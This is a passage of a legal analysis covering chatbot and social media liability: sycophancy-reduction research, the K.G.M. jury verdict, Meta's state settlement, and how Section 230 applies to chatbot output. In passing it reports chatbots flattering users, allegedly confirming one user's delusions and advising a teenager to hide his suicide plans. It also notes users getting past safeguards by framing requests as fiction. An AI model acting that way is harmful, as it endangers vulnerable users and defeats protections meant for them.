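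Evidence law could also limit how the Raines use the rollback. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the product was defective, because allowing that might discourage repairs. If the company denies that a precaution was feasible, a judge can still admit the repair as evidence that it was.

### Research on reducing sycophancy

Researchers have since developed more precise alternatives to restoring an old version. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measured sycophancy in six models by wording questions to lean one way and then the other, and recording how far the models' agreement shifted. Telling a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having it consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite reduced sycophancy to almost nothing, and the model still responded to real evidence.

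Other proposals change the training itself. Shapira and colleagues would subtract a penalty from the reward for agreement, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) recommends giving less weight to user satisfaction when it conflicts with a needed correction. Yang and colleagues would start earlier, by choosing better training data. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that sycophancy is built into any training based on which of two answers people prefer, and that collecting more ratings can't remove it. Even if that is right, a plaintiff only has to propose a safer model.

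These fixes can also create problems. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that a model trained to resist pressure may also resist good arguments. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) raises the same concern about methods that alter a model's internal workings, but says its test set was too small to measure the problem. If a nurse correctly points out that a chatbot has misread a dose, the chatbot needs to change its answer. Failure to do so would count against the alternative design in a risk-utility test, just as needless refusals do.

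Timing is another difficulty for the families. Under California's instruction, jurors consider whether a safer design was feasible when the company made the product. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the same principle to libel by AI, arguing that a model's design is not defective if nothing better was available at the time. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so methods published in 2026 are weak evidence of what OpenAI could have done then. But researchers had measured sycophancy by 2022 and had tried to reduce it with specially written training data by 2024. OpenAI also made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, and a plaintiff could argue that each one was a new chance to choose a safer design.

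Most of this research uses short exchanges about facts, opinions or everyday advice. A low score on such tests doesn't show that a model would respond safely to a suicidal teenager after months of conversation. The most useful evidence would come from running long simulated crisis conversations on both the version the person used and the proposed alternative. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the families' experts would probably need to get access to the old versions through discovery.

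## 2026: social media verdicts and the Meta settlement

No jury has yet judged the design of a chatbot. The closest case is K.G.M. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), from the plaintiff's lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, describes it as the first social media addiction case in the United States to reach a jury. On 25 March 2026, jurors in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman, whom her lawyers called Kaley. Judge Kuhl had dismissed the product liability claims in 2023, so the jurors decided whether the companies had been careless and whether they should have warned people, without applying either test for a defective design.

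### The K.G.M. trial

Kaley sued four companies, but TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and told the jury she was on social media "all day long" as a child. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. The trial lasted about a month, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified. Because of Section 230, jurors were told to ignore the content of the posts and videos she had seen.

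Meta blamed Kaley's turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube compared itself to television and said she had spent an average of about one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. But Shorts launched in 2020, when Kaley was about 14, so the average leaves out the years in which she says she became addicted.

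The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) has seven questions, which in plain words are:

1. Was Meta careless in designing or running Instagram?
2. Was that carelessness a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors who used it in a foreseeable way?
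4. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that users wouldn't recognise the danger?
5. Did Meta fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable company in its position have given a warning or safety instructions?
7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?

The jury answered yes to all seven questions, and did the same for those questions in the court's *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each claim. The same ten consistently sided with Kaley, and the other two dissented.

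News reports have sometimes overstated these findings. A juror could answer yes to the third question by deciding that a company either knew or should have known that its platform was dangerous or likely to be, but Huamani and Ortutay wrote that the jury determined the companies "knew." No question mentioned addiction or asked which feature was to blame. The first question also covered how the companies ran their apps, so jurors could have answered yes without objecting to the design.

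The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation. It then found that she had proved "malice, oppression, or fraud" by both companies with clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual "more likely than not", and added $3 million in punitive damages. In California, malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety, so this comes closer to a finding that the companies knew of the danger. But jurors gave a single answer for all three kinds of misconduct, so it is unclear which kind they found.

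Jurors assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. The *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct* listed only those two companies and required their shares to add up to 100%, so jurors could not assign a share to TikTok, Snap or Kaley's family. The split is therefore not an estimate of what caused Kaley's illness. How much social media contributes to such illnesses in general is a separate scientific question.

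Meta's share of the total was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. Meta took in $59.36 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, or $4.2 million about every nine minutes. The verdict mattered to the companies mainly because thousands of similar claims were pending.

### Judge Kuhl's order and the appeals

The companies asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to KSL's *Meta asks California judge to throw out landmark social media addiction verdict*, Meta relied on Section 230 and argued that the trial evidence had repeatedly connected Kaley's problems to what she watched, not to autoplay or endless scrolling.

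On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial. She said that Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and that jurors had been told repeatedly not to consider content, as The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026) reported. She also held that the First Amendment didn't protect the companies, and found ample evidence for the verdict and the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). She had rejected the same two defences in November 2025, when all four companies asked for summary judgment, as Ravia and Hammer (2026) noted in *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction*.

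The instruction to ignore content only partly answers Meta's argument. Courts generally assume that jurors follow instructions, but this one was hard to follow because a juror deciding whether an endless feed harmed a girl has to imagine her looking at some content.

Meta appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Google has said it will appeal too. They probably have a better chance of winning on Section 230 than on the evidence, because appeal courts usually defer to a jury on facts. The Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling on Section 230 may influence California's appeal courts, but it doesn't bind them.

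The companies can also cite Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who has held that Section 230 bars design claims about endless feeds and autoplay. If the appeal court agrees with her, it will have no way to tell how much the verdict depended on those features, because nobody asked the jurors which features they thought were negligently designed.

The failure-to-warn finding could save Kaley's award. The damages form let jurors compensate her if they answered yes to either the second question, on negligence, or the seventh, on warnings, and they answered yes to both. Gonzalez Rogers has reasoned that a company can warn users about a feature without changing what it publishes. The punitive damages would be harder to save this way, because jurors didn't say whether the malice, oppression or fraud lay in the design or in the failure to warn about it.

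A published appellate decision would also bind Judge Schulman in the ChatGPT cases. Its First Amendment analysis would probably be more useful to him than its Section 230 analysis, because Section 230 covers content provided by third parties and ChatGPT writes its own replies.

### The second Los Angeles trial

The next two teenagers due for trial in Los Angeles settled or dropped their claims, so neither case produced a verdict. The court then scheduled a joint trial for S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi. Both said they had started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other apps at about 9. They blamed autoplay and endless scrolling for compulsive habits, and alleged depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

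TikTok and YouTube settled with both S.J. and K.D.B. before the trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Meta settled with S.J. a few days before the trial and with K.D.B. on 30 October, two days after jury selection began. Snap, the only remaining defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

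These settlements make it hard to use the bellwethers to value the other cases, because companies have the most reason to settle with plaintiffs who look likely to win, and plaintiffs who expect to lose have the most reason to drop their cases. Lawyers have only K.G.M. and whatever they know privately about the payments to go on. But the companies settled four times with these two teenagers, the last time after the trial had begun, which at least suggests that they didn't consider K.G.M. a fluke that they could safely test at another trial.

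### New Mexico

Meta lost another case the day before the K.G.M. verdict. New Mexico's attorney general had accused it of exposing children to sexual predators, using evidence from undercover investigators on its platforms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a jury in Santa Fe sided with the state on 24 March after a short deliberation and returned a $375 million verdict. The jury found that Meta had harmed children's mental health and safety in violation of state law.

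The sum is more than 60 times the K.G.M. award, but the two aren't comparable. Kaley sued over her own injury and had to show that the apps were a substantial factor in it. A state that sues over a company's treatment of the public doesn't have to prove that a particular app caused a particular child's illness.

The second part of the New Mexico case concerned public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as public health. A judge decides such claims and can order the defendant to stop the nuisance or pay to repair its effects. In August the court entered a judgment of nearly $1 billion against Meta, according to the privacy group EPIC.

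In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a much larger sum, $25 billion, in a case unrelated to addiction. A jury had found that Meta misled Facebook users about data privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal.

### School districts

School districts have a harder case to make than Kaley did. They sue for their own costs, so they have to prove that the apps made students use them compulsively and that this use cost the schools money.

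Breathitt County, a rural district in Kentucky, was the first chosen for a federal trial. It sued for negligence and public nuisance. Its superintendent, Phillip Watts, testified that from 2017 he spent about a fifth of his working time on problems related to social media. The companies asked for summary judgment on five grounds, and Gonzalez Rogers rejected them all in *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

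One of their arguments was that Breathitt had sued too late, because it had installed a filter to block social media in 2016 and the superintendent's testimony showed that it knew about the trouble by 2017. Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument, saying the companies were confusing content with design. A superintendent who deals with what students post doesn't necessarily know that the apps have defective parental controls. The same distinction between content and design protects platforms from many claims.

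The judge also cited company documents about schools. In 2015 a Meta employee, discussing feedback from teenagers, wrote that one thing to optimize for was "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk" in a chemistry lesson. Snap found that users added 47% more friends from group chats during the back-to-school months, and that this helped keep them active for the rest of the school year.

Such documents could anger a jury, but they don't fit the remaining design claims well. The judge allowed Breathitt to seek damages only over weak age checks and parental controls, a lack of tools for limiting screen time, and obstacles to closing an account. She again excluded claims over the endless feed, the algorithms and the lack of blocks during school hours. She also excluded claims over default time limits, on which her 2023 order had contradicted itself. Breathitt would have had to persuade jurors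 that the permitted defects were a substantial factor in the disruption, even though the excluded ones seem more likely to keep a pupil on the phone in class.

Breathitt settled with all the companies, so no jury had to decide. The settlement leaves open how much of a school's costs a court would attribute to the permitted defects, the question other districts most need answered.

School districts have done worse in California's state courts. In November 2026 an appeal court refused to revive claims by four districts, in California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. It agreed with the trial court that they could not sue for negligence or nuisance. The ruling doesn't prevent teenagers from suing, because their claims are for their own injuries. It also doesn't end the federal cases, where Gonzalez Rogers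 applies the law of each district's state, such as Kentucky law for Breathitt. But a California district in federal court now has a state appeal decision against it.

### The states' settlement with Meta

The states' own case against Meta went to trial in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Four states, California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, were pursuing consumer protection claims, and twenty-nine were pursuing claims under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which restricts collecting data from children under 13. Gonzalez Rogers had refused in June to decide the case for Meta without a trial. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, she found real factual disputes over whether Meta had deceived the public, whether its design was harmful, and what it knew about users under 13.

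Eight days into the trial, the two sides announced a settlement. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate agreement worth more than $1 billion, which largely explains why some reports put the total at $17 billion and others at $18 billion. Meta's list of participants (Meta, 2026) does not include Florida or New Mexico.

The parties called the settlement a proposal that needed court approval. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day by signing a consent judgment, which turns an agreement into a court order.

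PPC Land also calculated from the payment schedules that Meta must pay the states other than Texas $11.66 billion in ten annual instalments. It will owe another $5.02 billion only if its main rivals accept similar restrictions and the most profitable of them make comparable payments. Meta must also pay $75 million for the states' legal costs and $459 million to resolve older complaints about Facebook sharing users' data. The guaranteed instalments come to about $1.17 billion a year, less than Meta earns from advertising in two days.

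#### What Meta has to change

The main restrictions are default settings for users under 18 that only a parent can loosen. Some become stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube adopt equivalent rules.

| Term | At first | If all three rivals adopt equivalent rules |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour per app, two hours in total |
| Overnight block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
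| Duration of the limit and the block | Five years | Ten years |

Most of the other terms last ten years. Meta must mute notifications during school hours and overnight, hide like counts, and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay and choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow. They will see a notice after 15 minutes of continuous use and longer or more prominent interruptions after 60 and 90 minutes in a day.

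The two-hour limit doesn't count messages or videos of at least 22 minutes, so a teenager who has used up the allowance on short clips can keep watching long ones until midnight. Exempting long videos makes sense if the danger lies in rapid, endless scrolling, but it makes the limit less helpful to a child who is losing sleep or homework time.

These measures will reach the intended users only if the age checks work. Within a year, any outside company's age-checking method that Meta uses must mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 or 17. Meta's own methods have looser limits at first. An independent auditor will test compliance and report to the states, and Meta must supply data on how well the interruptions work.

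In the settlement, Meta accepted night-time blocks, school-hour blocks and default time limits. The states could not have won these through the federal design claims, because Gonzalez Rogers had held that Section 230 bars claims over their absence. A defendant can agree to more than a court could impose on it, and critics object to this. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* lists the complaint that some of the changes would violate the First Amendment if a statute required them, and the concern that stronger age checks threaten privacy and anonymity.

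#### Legal effect

The settlement sets requirements for Meta's future conduct that courts can enforce, but it makes no findings about Meta's past conduct. Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability. The settlement will cost Meta almost 3,000 times as much as the K.G.M. verdict, yet only the verdict includes a finding that Meta was negligent.

Individuals and school districts can still sue over their own injuries. But they can't sue Meta for breaking the agreement, and the agreement sets no standard of care in states that didn't join. Federal evidence rules also generally prevent them from using the agreement to prove that Meta was at fault. The new features may be more useful to them than the agreement. If Meta denied that a default time limit was feasible, a plaintiff could ask to use the features as evidence, just as the Raines could with OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o.

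#### The part that depends on rivals

Meta's announcement names only YouTube and TikTok as companies whose cooperation would release the extra money. Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) also includes Snap, as does the agreement itself, according to PPC Land. The accounts probably differ because all three companies must adopt the restrictions, but only those with annual profits above $10 billion must make matching payments.

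The condition addresses a real problem, because a teenager locked out of Instagram after two hours can open TikTok, and Meta then loses the advertising revenue without the child getting any more sleep. But YouTube and TikTok have little reason to join voluntarily, since they would have to pay the states and lose some of the time teenagers spend on their apps. Meta's incentives are mixed, because it keeps the $5.02 billion if its rivals hold out for the full ten years. The states have the clearest interest in forcing the other companies to adopt the same limits, either by suing them or by passing laws.

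New competitors can be added to the condition once they have at least 5 million teenage users a month in the United States and those users average 30 minutes a day. The agreement excludes products that are mainly AI chatbots, however popular they become, so a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can still switch to a chatbot.

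## Section 230, from social media posts to generated text

Meta's settlement with the states ended their trial before an appeal court could rule on Meta's main defence, Section 230. Thousands of other social media suits still depend on whether that defence applies. The question is different for chatbot makers because their own software writes most of what users read.

### What a company has to show

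Congress passed Section 230 because two libel cases had given online services a reason to stop moderating (Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc., & another*, 2026). In 1991 a federal court refused to hold CompuServe, an early online service, liable for a newsletter in its library because the company had almost no control over the newsletter's content. In 1995 a New York court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as the publisher of a user's defamatory comments because Prodigy removed some offensive messages. Congress wanted services to be able to delete some user posts without becoming liable for the rest.

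The Section 230 defence has three elements, which the Ninth Circuit applied to Snapchat's Speed Filter: an interactive computer service, a claim that treats the company as publisher or speaker, and information from another provider. Almost any website or app is an interactive computer service, since the definition covers any system that gives several users access to a server, so the arguments are mostly about the other two elements. A company that is responsible even "in part" for information counts as its provider. A single piece of text can therefore have several providers, and Section 230 doesn't protect a company that is one of them from claims over that text.

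The Ninth Circuit explained how much a company has to contribute to unlawful content to lose Section 230 protection in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). Roommates.com, which matched people looking for somewhere to live, made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children by choosing from a menu of answers. The court held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality", and that Roommates.com had done so by writing those questions and answers. But the company kept its protection for a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked, even if some wrote something discriminatory.

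The court also gave an example that is useful for thinking about chatbots. A website that corrects the spelling in a user's post is still protected. But if it deletes "not" from a sentence saying someone did not steal a painting, it loses that protection because it has supplied the libel itself.

### Appeal courts disagree about design claims

Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled on the platforms' features one by one in 2023, but a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and appeals courts have since disagreed about what it means to treat a company as a publisher.

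Meta favours a broad reading, in which a publisher is anyone in the business of publishing and Section 230 covers decisions about how, when, for how long and to whom a company shows a post. The narrow reading comes from libel law, where a publisher is liable for spreading something harmful that another person wrote. On that reading, Section 230 covers a claim only if it blames both the company for spreading information and the information itself. A claim that an endless feed addicts children whatever the posts contain would fall outside Section 230.

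The Fourth Circuit has used the narrow reading since 2022 but still ruled for Facebook in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The plaintiff, whose father was killed in the 2015 mass shooting at a church in Charleston, South Carolina, alleged that Facebook's algorithm had radicalized the gunman. The court held that Section 230 barred her product liability claim, because she couldn't show that the algorithm was dangerous without showing that it favoured one type of content over another.

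The Ninth Circuit has ruled both ways, depending on what the plaintiff blamed. *Estate of Bride v. Yolo* (2024) concerned an app for anonymous messages that teenagers used to bully each other. The court held that Section 230 barred the product liability claims, which blamed the company for the bullies' messages, but not a claim that the company had broken its promise to unmask bullies. In *Doe v. Grindr* (2025), the court held that Section 230 barred a suit by a man who at 15 had met adult abusers through a dating app, because the features he criticized existed to help users communicate. A few months later, the court let two boys sue X over a defective system for reporting child sexual abuse material (Berg, 2025, *9th Circ. Partially Revives Child Porn Victims' Suit Against X*).

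The Ninth Circuit may reconsider its approach, as two Rohingya women who allege that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages in Myanmar have asked the full court to rehear their case. Meta replied that the court doesn't need to revisit its interpretation of Section 230 (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

The Third Circuit's decision in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) was worse for platforms. A 10-year-old girl had died attempting a dangerous challenge from a video that TikTok recommended to her. The court asked who had supplied the information and, relying on *Moody*, reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

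#### State high courts

The highest courts of Massachusetts and Nevada have allowed addiction claims to proceed. Massachusetts alleges that Instagram turns on about 40 kinds of notification by default, and that Meta added a delay between a user's swipe and the next post to build anticipation, as a slot machine does. In April 2026 the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts adopted the narrow reading and held that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims, because the state was not blaming any particular post and its deception claims concerned Meta's own statements about safety. The judges were "not persuaded" by Gonzalez Rogers, who they said had not considered the statute's roots in libel law.

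Goldman, in *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230*, criticized the ruling, which he summarized as protecting a platform's choice of what to publish but not how to present it. He wrote that once the court had made that distinction, it could uphold every claim.

Nevada's Supreme Court made a similar distinction in a 2025 case against TikTok, holding that Section 230 doesn't cover "content-neutral design features". It then ruled against Snap in February 2026 and Meta in April. In *Catching Up on Some Social Media Addiction Rulings*, Goldman thought the judges had written the Snap opinion to reach the result they wanted, and he graded it as a mediocre exam answer.

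Meta's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asked the US Supreme Court in August to review the Nevada decision. Meta counts eight courts on its side, including the high courts of Texas and Wisconsin, and four against it. The count makes Meta's position look stronger than it is. It puts the Ninth Circuit on Meta's side, although that court allowed the claims over the Speed Filter and X's reporting system. Several of the other decisions are also more than five years old and concern criminals who used a website to reach their victims. The Massachusetts judges found that in every case Meta had cited to them except the Gonzalez Rogers litigation, the alleged harm came from what somebody had posted. Meta's closest precedent is probably a 2025 New York appeal decision that Section 230 barred claims over the mass shooting in Buffalo. The plaintiffs in that case blamed addictive features, but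 they also blamed the violent posts those features had delivered.

Meta has a better argument based on the ordinary meaning of "publisher". If a state told a newspaper how large to make its headlines, or which stories to put on the front page, most people would say the state was regulating it as a publisher. But if the newspaper used poisonous ink, nobody would say a poisoned reader was suing it as a publisher. An endless feed is like the headlines in that it determines how much people read, but it is like the ink if it harms them whatever they read. Whether it does is a question of fact, and courts have been answering it from the complaints alone.

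### The Ninth Circuit ruling of 10 August 2026

The Ninth Circuit did not reach the question in the federal social media cases. Meta and TikTok had appealed after Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss claims by school districts and states, and the plaintiffs had appealed over the claims she had cut back. In FindLaw's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that all the appeals had come too early.

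A party in federal court normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing. An exception covers rulings that conclusively decide an important question, separate from the merits, that an appeal court could not effectively review later. Some government officials can use this exception because they have immunity from suit, a right not to face trial at all. An appeal after the trial would come too late to protect that right. A company with only a defence to liability can wait, because an appeal court can reverse the judgment if the company wrongly loses at trial.

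Meta argued that Section 230 gives immunity from suit because one of its sentences bars both bringing a "cause of action" and imposing liability under an inconsistent state law. Meta said that if the first half of that sentence only protected companies from liability, the second half would be redundant. Nguyen answered that Congress may have wanted to cover court orders as well as damages, or may have repeated itself to be safe. The original House bill didn't contain the sentence, and the congressional report described the changes that included it as minor. She added that when Congress wants to spare people a trial, it says so clearly, as it did in a law protecting those who supply treatments in a public health emergency.

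The appeals failed the other conditions too. Gonzalez Rogers had not conclusively decided how Section 230 applied, since she had let the failure-to-warn claims continue only "for now" and had said she was sceptical of them. The question couldn't be separated from the merits, because a court has to examine what each plaintiff alleges before deciding whether the claim treats Meta as a publisher.

Section 230 is therefore a defence to liability in the Ninth Circuit, as it has been in the Tenth since 2016. The court did not decide whether Section 230 bars claims about endless feeds, autoplay or any other feature. Its ruling removed an obstacle to the states' trial, which began eight days later.

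The Massachusetts court had read the same sentence the other way in April. It held that each half of the sentence must add meaning, so companies have immunity from suit and can appeal early. Meta's early appeal could therefore proceed, but it lost on the merits. California's Supreme Court also wrote in 2018 that the statute was meant to spare companies the burden of defending such claims. The state judges handling the Los Angeles and San Francisco cases may give that statement more weight than Nguyen's opinion.

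#### The cost of waiting

EFF objects that Meta can afford years of litigation but a community message board can't. A small service that expects to pay for document searches, expert witnesses and perhaps a trial before it can establish its defence has good reason to delete a lawful post as soon as somebody threatens to sue. It might also filter posts in advance or stop letting people post. EFF notes that in *Roommates.com* the full Ninth Circuit said the statute should protect websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles". Nguyen cited that case for other points but did not address this passage.

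In *section 230*, a collection of posts on the Techdirt blog, Masnick and Beadon (2026) also treat early dismissal as the law's main benefit. EPIC, which supported the plaintiffs, welcomed the decision and argues in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that companies were trying to avoid discovery of their internal documents.

EFF's concern is reasonable, but the ruling affects fewer cases than EFF's criticism might suggest. A service can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a claim under Section 230, and the case ends if the judge agrees. The ruling burdens services whose trial judge wrongly rejects the defence. Even then, the judge can permit an early appeal, although Gonzalez Rogers refused Meta's request for one on the first group of personal injury claims. EFF argues from incentives that this remaining risk would lead services to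 remove lawful posts, but it doesn't measure how often they would.

### Four kinds of chatbot output

A chatbot is probably an "interactive computer service" under Section 230, because it gives many users access to a company's servers. Claims over missing age checks or parental controls don't treat the chatbot's maker as a publisher. If a claim is about the chatbot's text, the outcome depends mainly on who supplied that text.

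Suppose a woman with epilepsy asks a chatbot whether she can suddenly stop taking her medicine. It wrongly tells her she can, and she is injured. The chatbot could have produced that answer in four ways.

#### Newly written text

If the model composed the answer itself, the company would probably lose the Section 230 defence. No other person wrote the answer, and the company built and trained the system that did, so the company is responsible at least "in part" for creating it. The false statement is also what makes the answer harmful. The model composed most of the messages in the Character.AI and ChatGPT complaints, including the replies that allegedly confirmed Stein-Erik Soelberg's delusions.

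#### A near-verbatim quotation

The chatbot might instead have searched the web, found a forum post saying the medicine is safe to stop, and repeated the post almost word for word with a link. The company would be in much the same position as a search engine. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit protected Yelp, a review site, because Yelp had done nothing to make a user's review more defamatory. A chatbot maker could make the same argument about the forum post.

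In the Third Circuit, the woman could reply that choosing this post from millions was the company's own expression, as TikTok's recommendation was. The company's argument would also be weaker if the model had reproduced the post from its training instead of looking it up. Models sometimes change words when they do this, and the company might be unable to identify the person who supposedly provided the information.

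#### A summary of search results

Summaries are a harder case, such as when a chatbot reads five web pages and condenses them into two sentences. Section 230's definitions include companies whose software can "digest" or "reorganize" content. Meta emphasizes those words in its petition to show that Congress expected services to do more than pass posts along unchanged. A chatbot maker could argue that a summary is a digest.

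But those words only help define an interactive computer service. They don't establish that someone else supplied the information, and a company can be both a service and an information content provider. A court would need to compare the summary with its sources. If one of the pages said stopping suddenly was safe, and the chatbot repeated it, the company would have a fair argument that the page's author was responsible. If the page said it was *not* safe and the chatbot dropped the "not", the company would be like the website in the stolen painting example.

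Many cases fall in between. For example, a chatbot might combine a page about one medicine with a page saying that patients can suddenly stop taking a different one. Every fact would come from somebody else, but the material contribution test points towards liability because the model's combination of them would make the answer false and dangerous.

#### A character written by another user

Character.AI lets users create characters for other people to talk to. The creator might write a name, a greeting and a description, and the company's model then generates the character's replies. Suppose a user created a "doctor" with instructions to tell everyone to stop taking their medicine, and the woman took its advice.

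The creator's description and greeting are information from another provider. A claim that the company should have found and removed the character closely resembles a claim against a publisher. The conversation is different because, although the creator supplied the dangerous idea, the model wrote the sentences and adapted them to what the woman had said. The model generates new text for each reader, whereas the blank box on Roommates.com displayed only what users typed. That difference would weaken an argument by the company that its model is a similarly neutral tool.

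A court might reasonably protect the company if the model did little more than carry out the creator's instruction. It would have less reason to do so if the creator had asked only for a friendly doctor and the model had come up with the bad advice. Many characters are like the friendly doctor, in that the creator wrote a short description and the model wrote thousands of lines of dialogue the creator never imagined.

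### The case for immunity, and the replies

The most ambitious argument for chatbot makers would cover all four kinds of output. It would say that the company merely transforms information from other people, because a language model learns from text that others wrote and writes nothing until a user gives it a prompt. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that Section 230 covered Google when it turned locksmiths' addresses, some of them fake, into pins on a map. Chatbot makers could argue that their models do the same kind of thing in a much more elaborate way.

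The part of this argument about user prompts is the stronger one. If a user types a false accusation against a neighbour and asks ChatGPT to correct the grammar, the user has supplied the libel. The same may be true if a user spends an hour persuading a model to repeat a particular sentence. OpenAI could make a similar point about users who got around its safeguards by saying they were writing fiction. But the plaintiffs in the injury suits mostly complain about what ChatGPT added, such as its alleged advice to Adam Raine not to leave a sign of his plans.

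The argument that generated text is third-party content because the model learned from other people's writing would also imply that a novelist who learned to write by reading isn't the author of her own novel. A map pin corresponds to an address that a business supplied, but a sentence from a language model usually can't be traced to any particular author. The developer also chooses the training data and shapes the model's answers in post-training.

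*Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*, a law firm's blog, warns that extending Section 230 to "algorithmic 'authorship'" would give blanket immunity to the makers of expressive machines. The law professor Ryan Calo told the Daily Journal that the statute doesn't apply because OpenAI is the publisher of ChatGPT's output. His conclusion is probably right for newly written text, but the reason is that OpenAI also helped to create the output. Being a publisher isn't enough to rule out Section 230, which exists to protect publishers of other people's information.

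Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, agree with Calo's conclusion. They told *The Washington Post* in March 2023 that the law should not protect generative AI tools such as ChatGPT. Cox reasoned that a company qualifies for protection only if it did not help create or develop the content. Courts give little weight to what legislators say about a law decades later, but Cox's reasoning closely follows the statute's wording.

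Justice Neil Gorsuch had raised the same point a month earlier, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said that AI can now write poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and asked the lawyers to assume that the statute doesn't protect such work. His remark has no legal force because he made it during argument, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230. But his distinction fits the four kinds of output well, since a summary might count as digesting and a newly written answer would not.

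Section 230 is also hard to combine with the companies' free speech defence. To use Section 230, OpenAI has to argue that ChatGPT's words came from someone else. If it also argues that the words are its own expression under the First Amendment, plaintiffs can quote that against it, and in the Third Circuit that argument would defeat the Section 230 defence. The company can reduce the conflict by relying on its users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did. Plaintiffs have a similar problem. Meta complains that to avoid Section 230 they call its design choices the company's own, and to avoid the First Amendment they deny that those choices are expression.

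### Pleadings and bills

OpenAI has raised Section 230 in at least one injury case, arguing in its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit that the statute bars their claims, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Defendants usually list every plausible defence in an answer because they may lose the right to use one they leave out, so this doesn't show that OpenAI expects to win on this ground.

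No court is known to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot maker in an injury case. If a federal judge in California rejects the defence in *Lyons* or in the father's suit against Google, the August ruling means the company will normally have to wait until the case ends to appeal.

Congress could settle the question sooner. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have denied services the defence against claims involving their use or provision of generative AI. Hawley asked the Senate to pass it without a vote that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill expired with that Congress.

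The bill would have made little difference to newly written text, which Section 230 probably doesn't protect. It would have mattered more for quotations and summaries. Because it covered any "use" of generative AI, it might also have reached a social network that used a model to translate a user's libellous post, even if the translation was perfect. A narrower law could treat a company as an information content provider for whatever its model adds, and keep its protection for faithful quotations.

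## Failure to warn users, parents and third parties

A company may have to warn people that its product is dangerous even where Section 230 protects the product's design. The K.G.M. jury found against Meta and YouTube for failing to warn as well as for how they designed and ran their apps. Many of the suits against chatbot makers also claim failure to warn.

### What plaintiffs have to prove

A plaintiff claiming failure to warn must prove that the product had a danger the maker knew about or could have discovered, that ordinary users would not have recognised the danger, that the maker gave no adequate warning, and that an adequate warning would have changed what happened.

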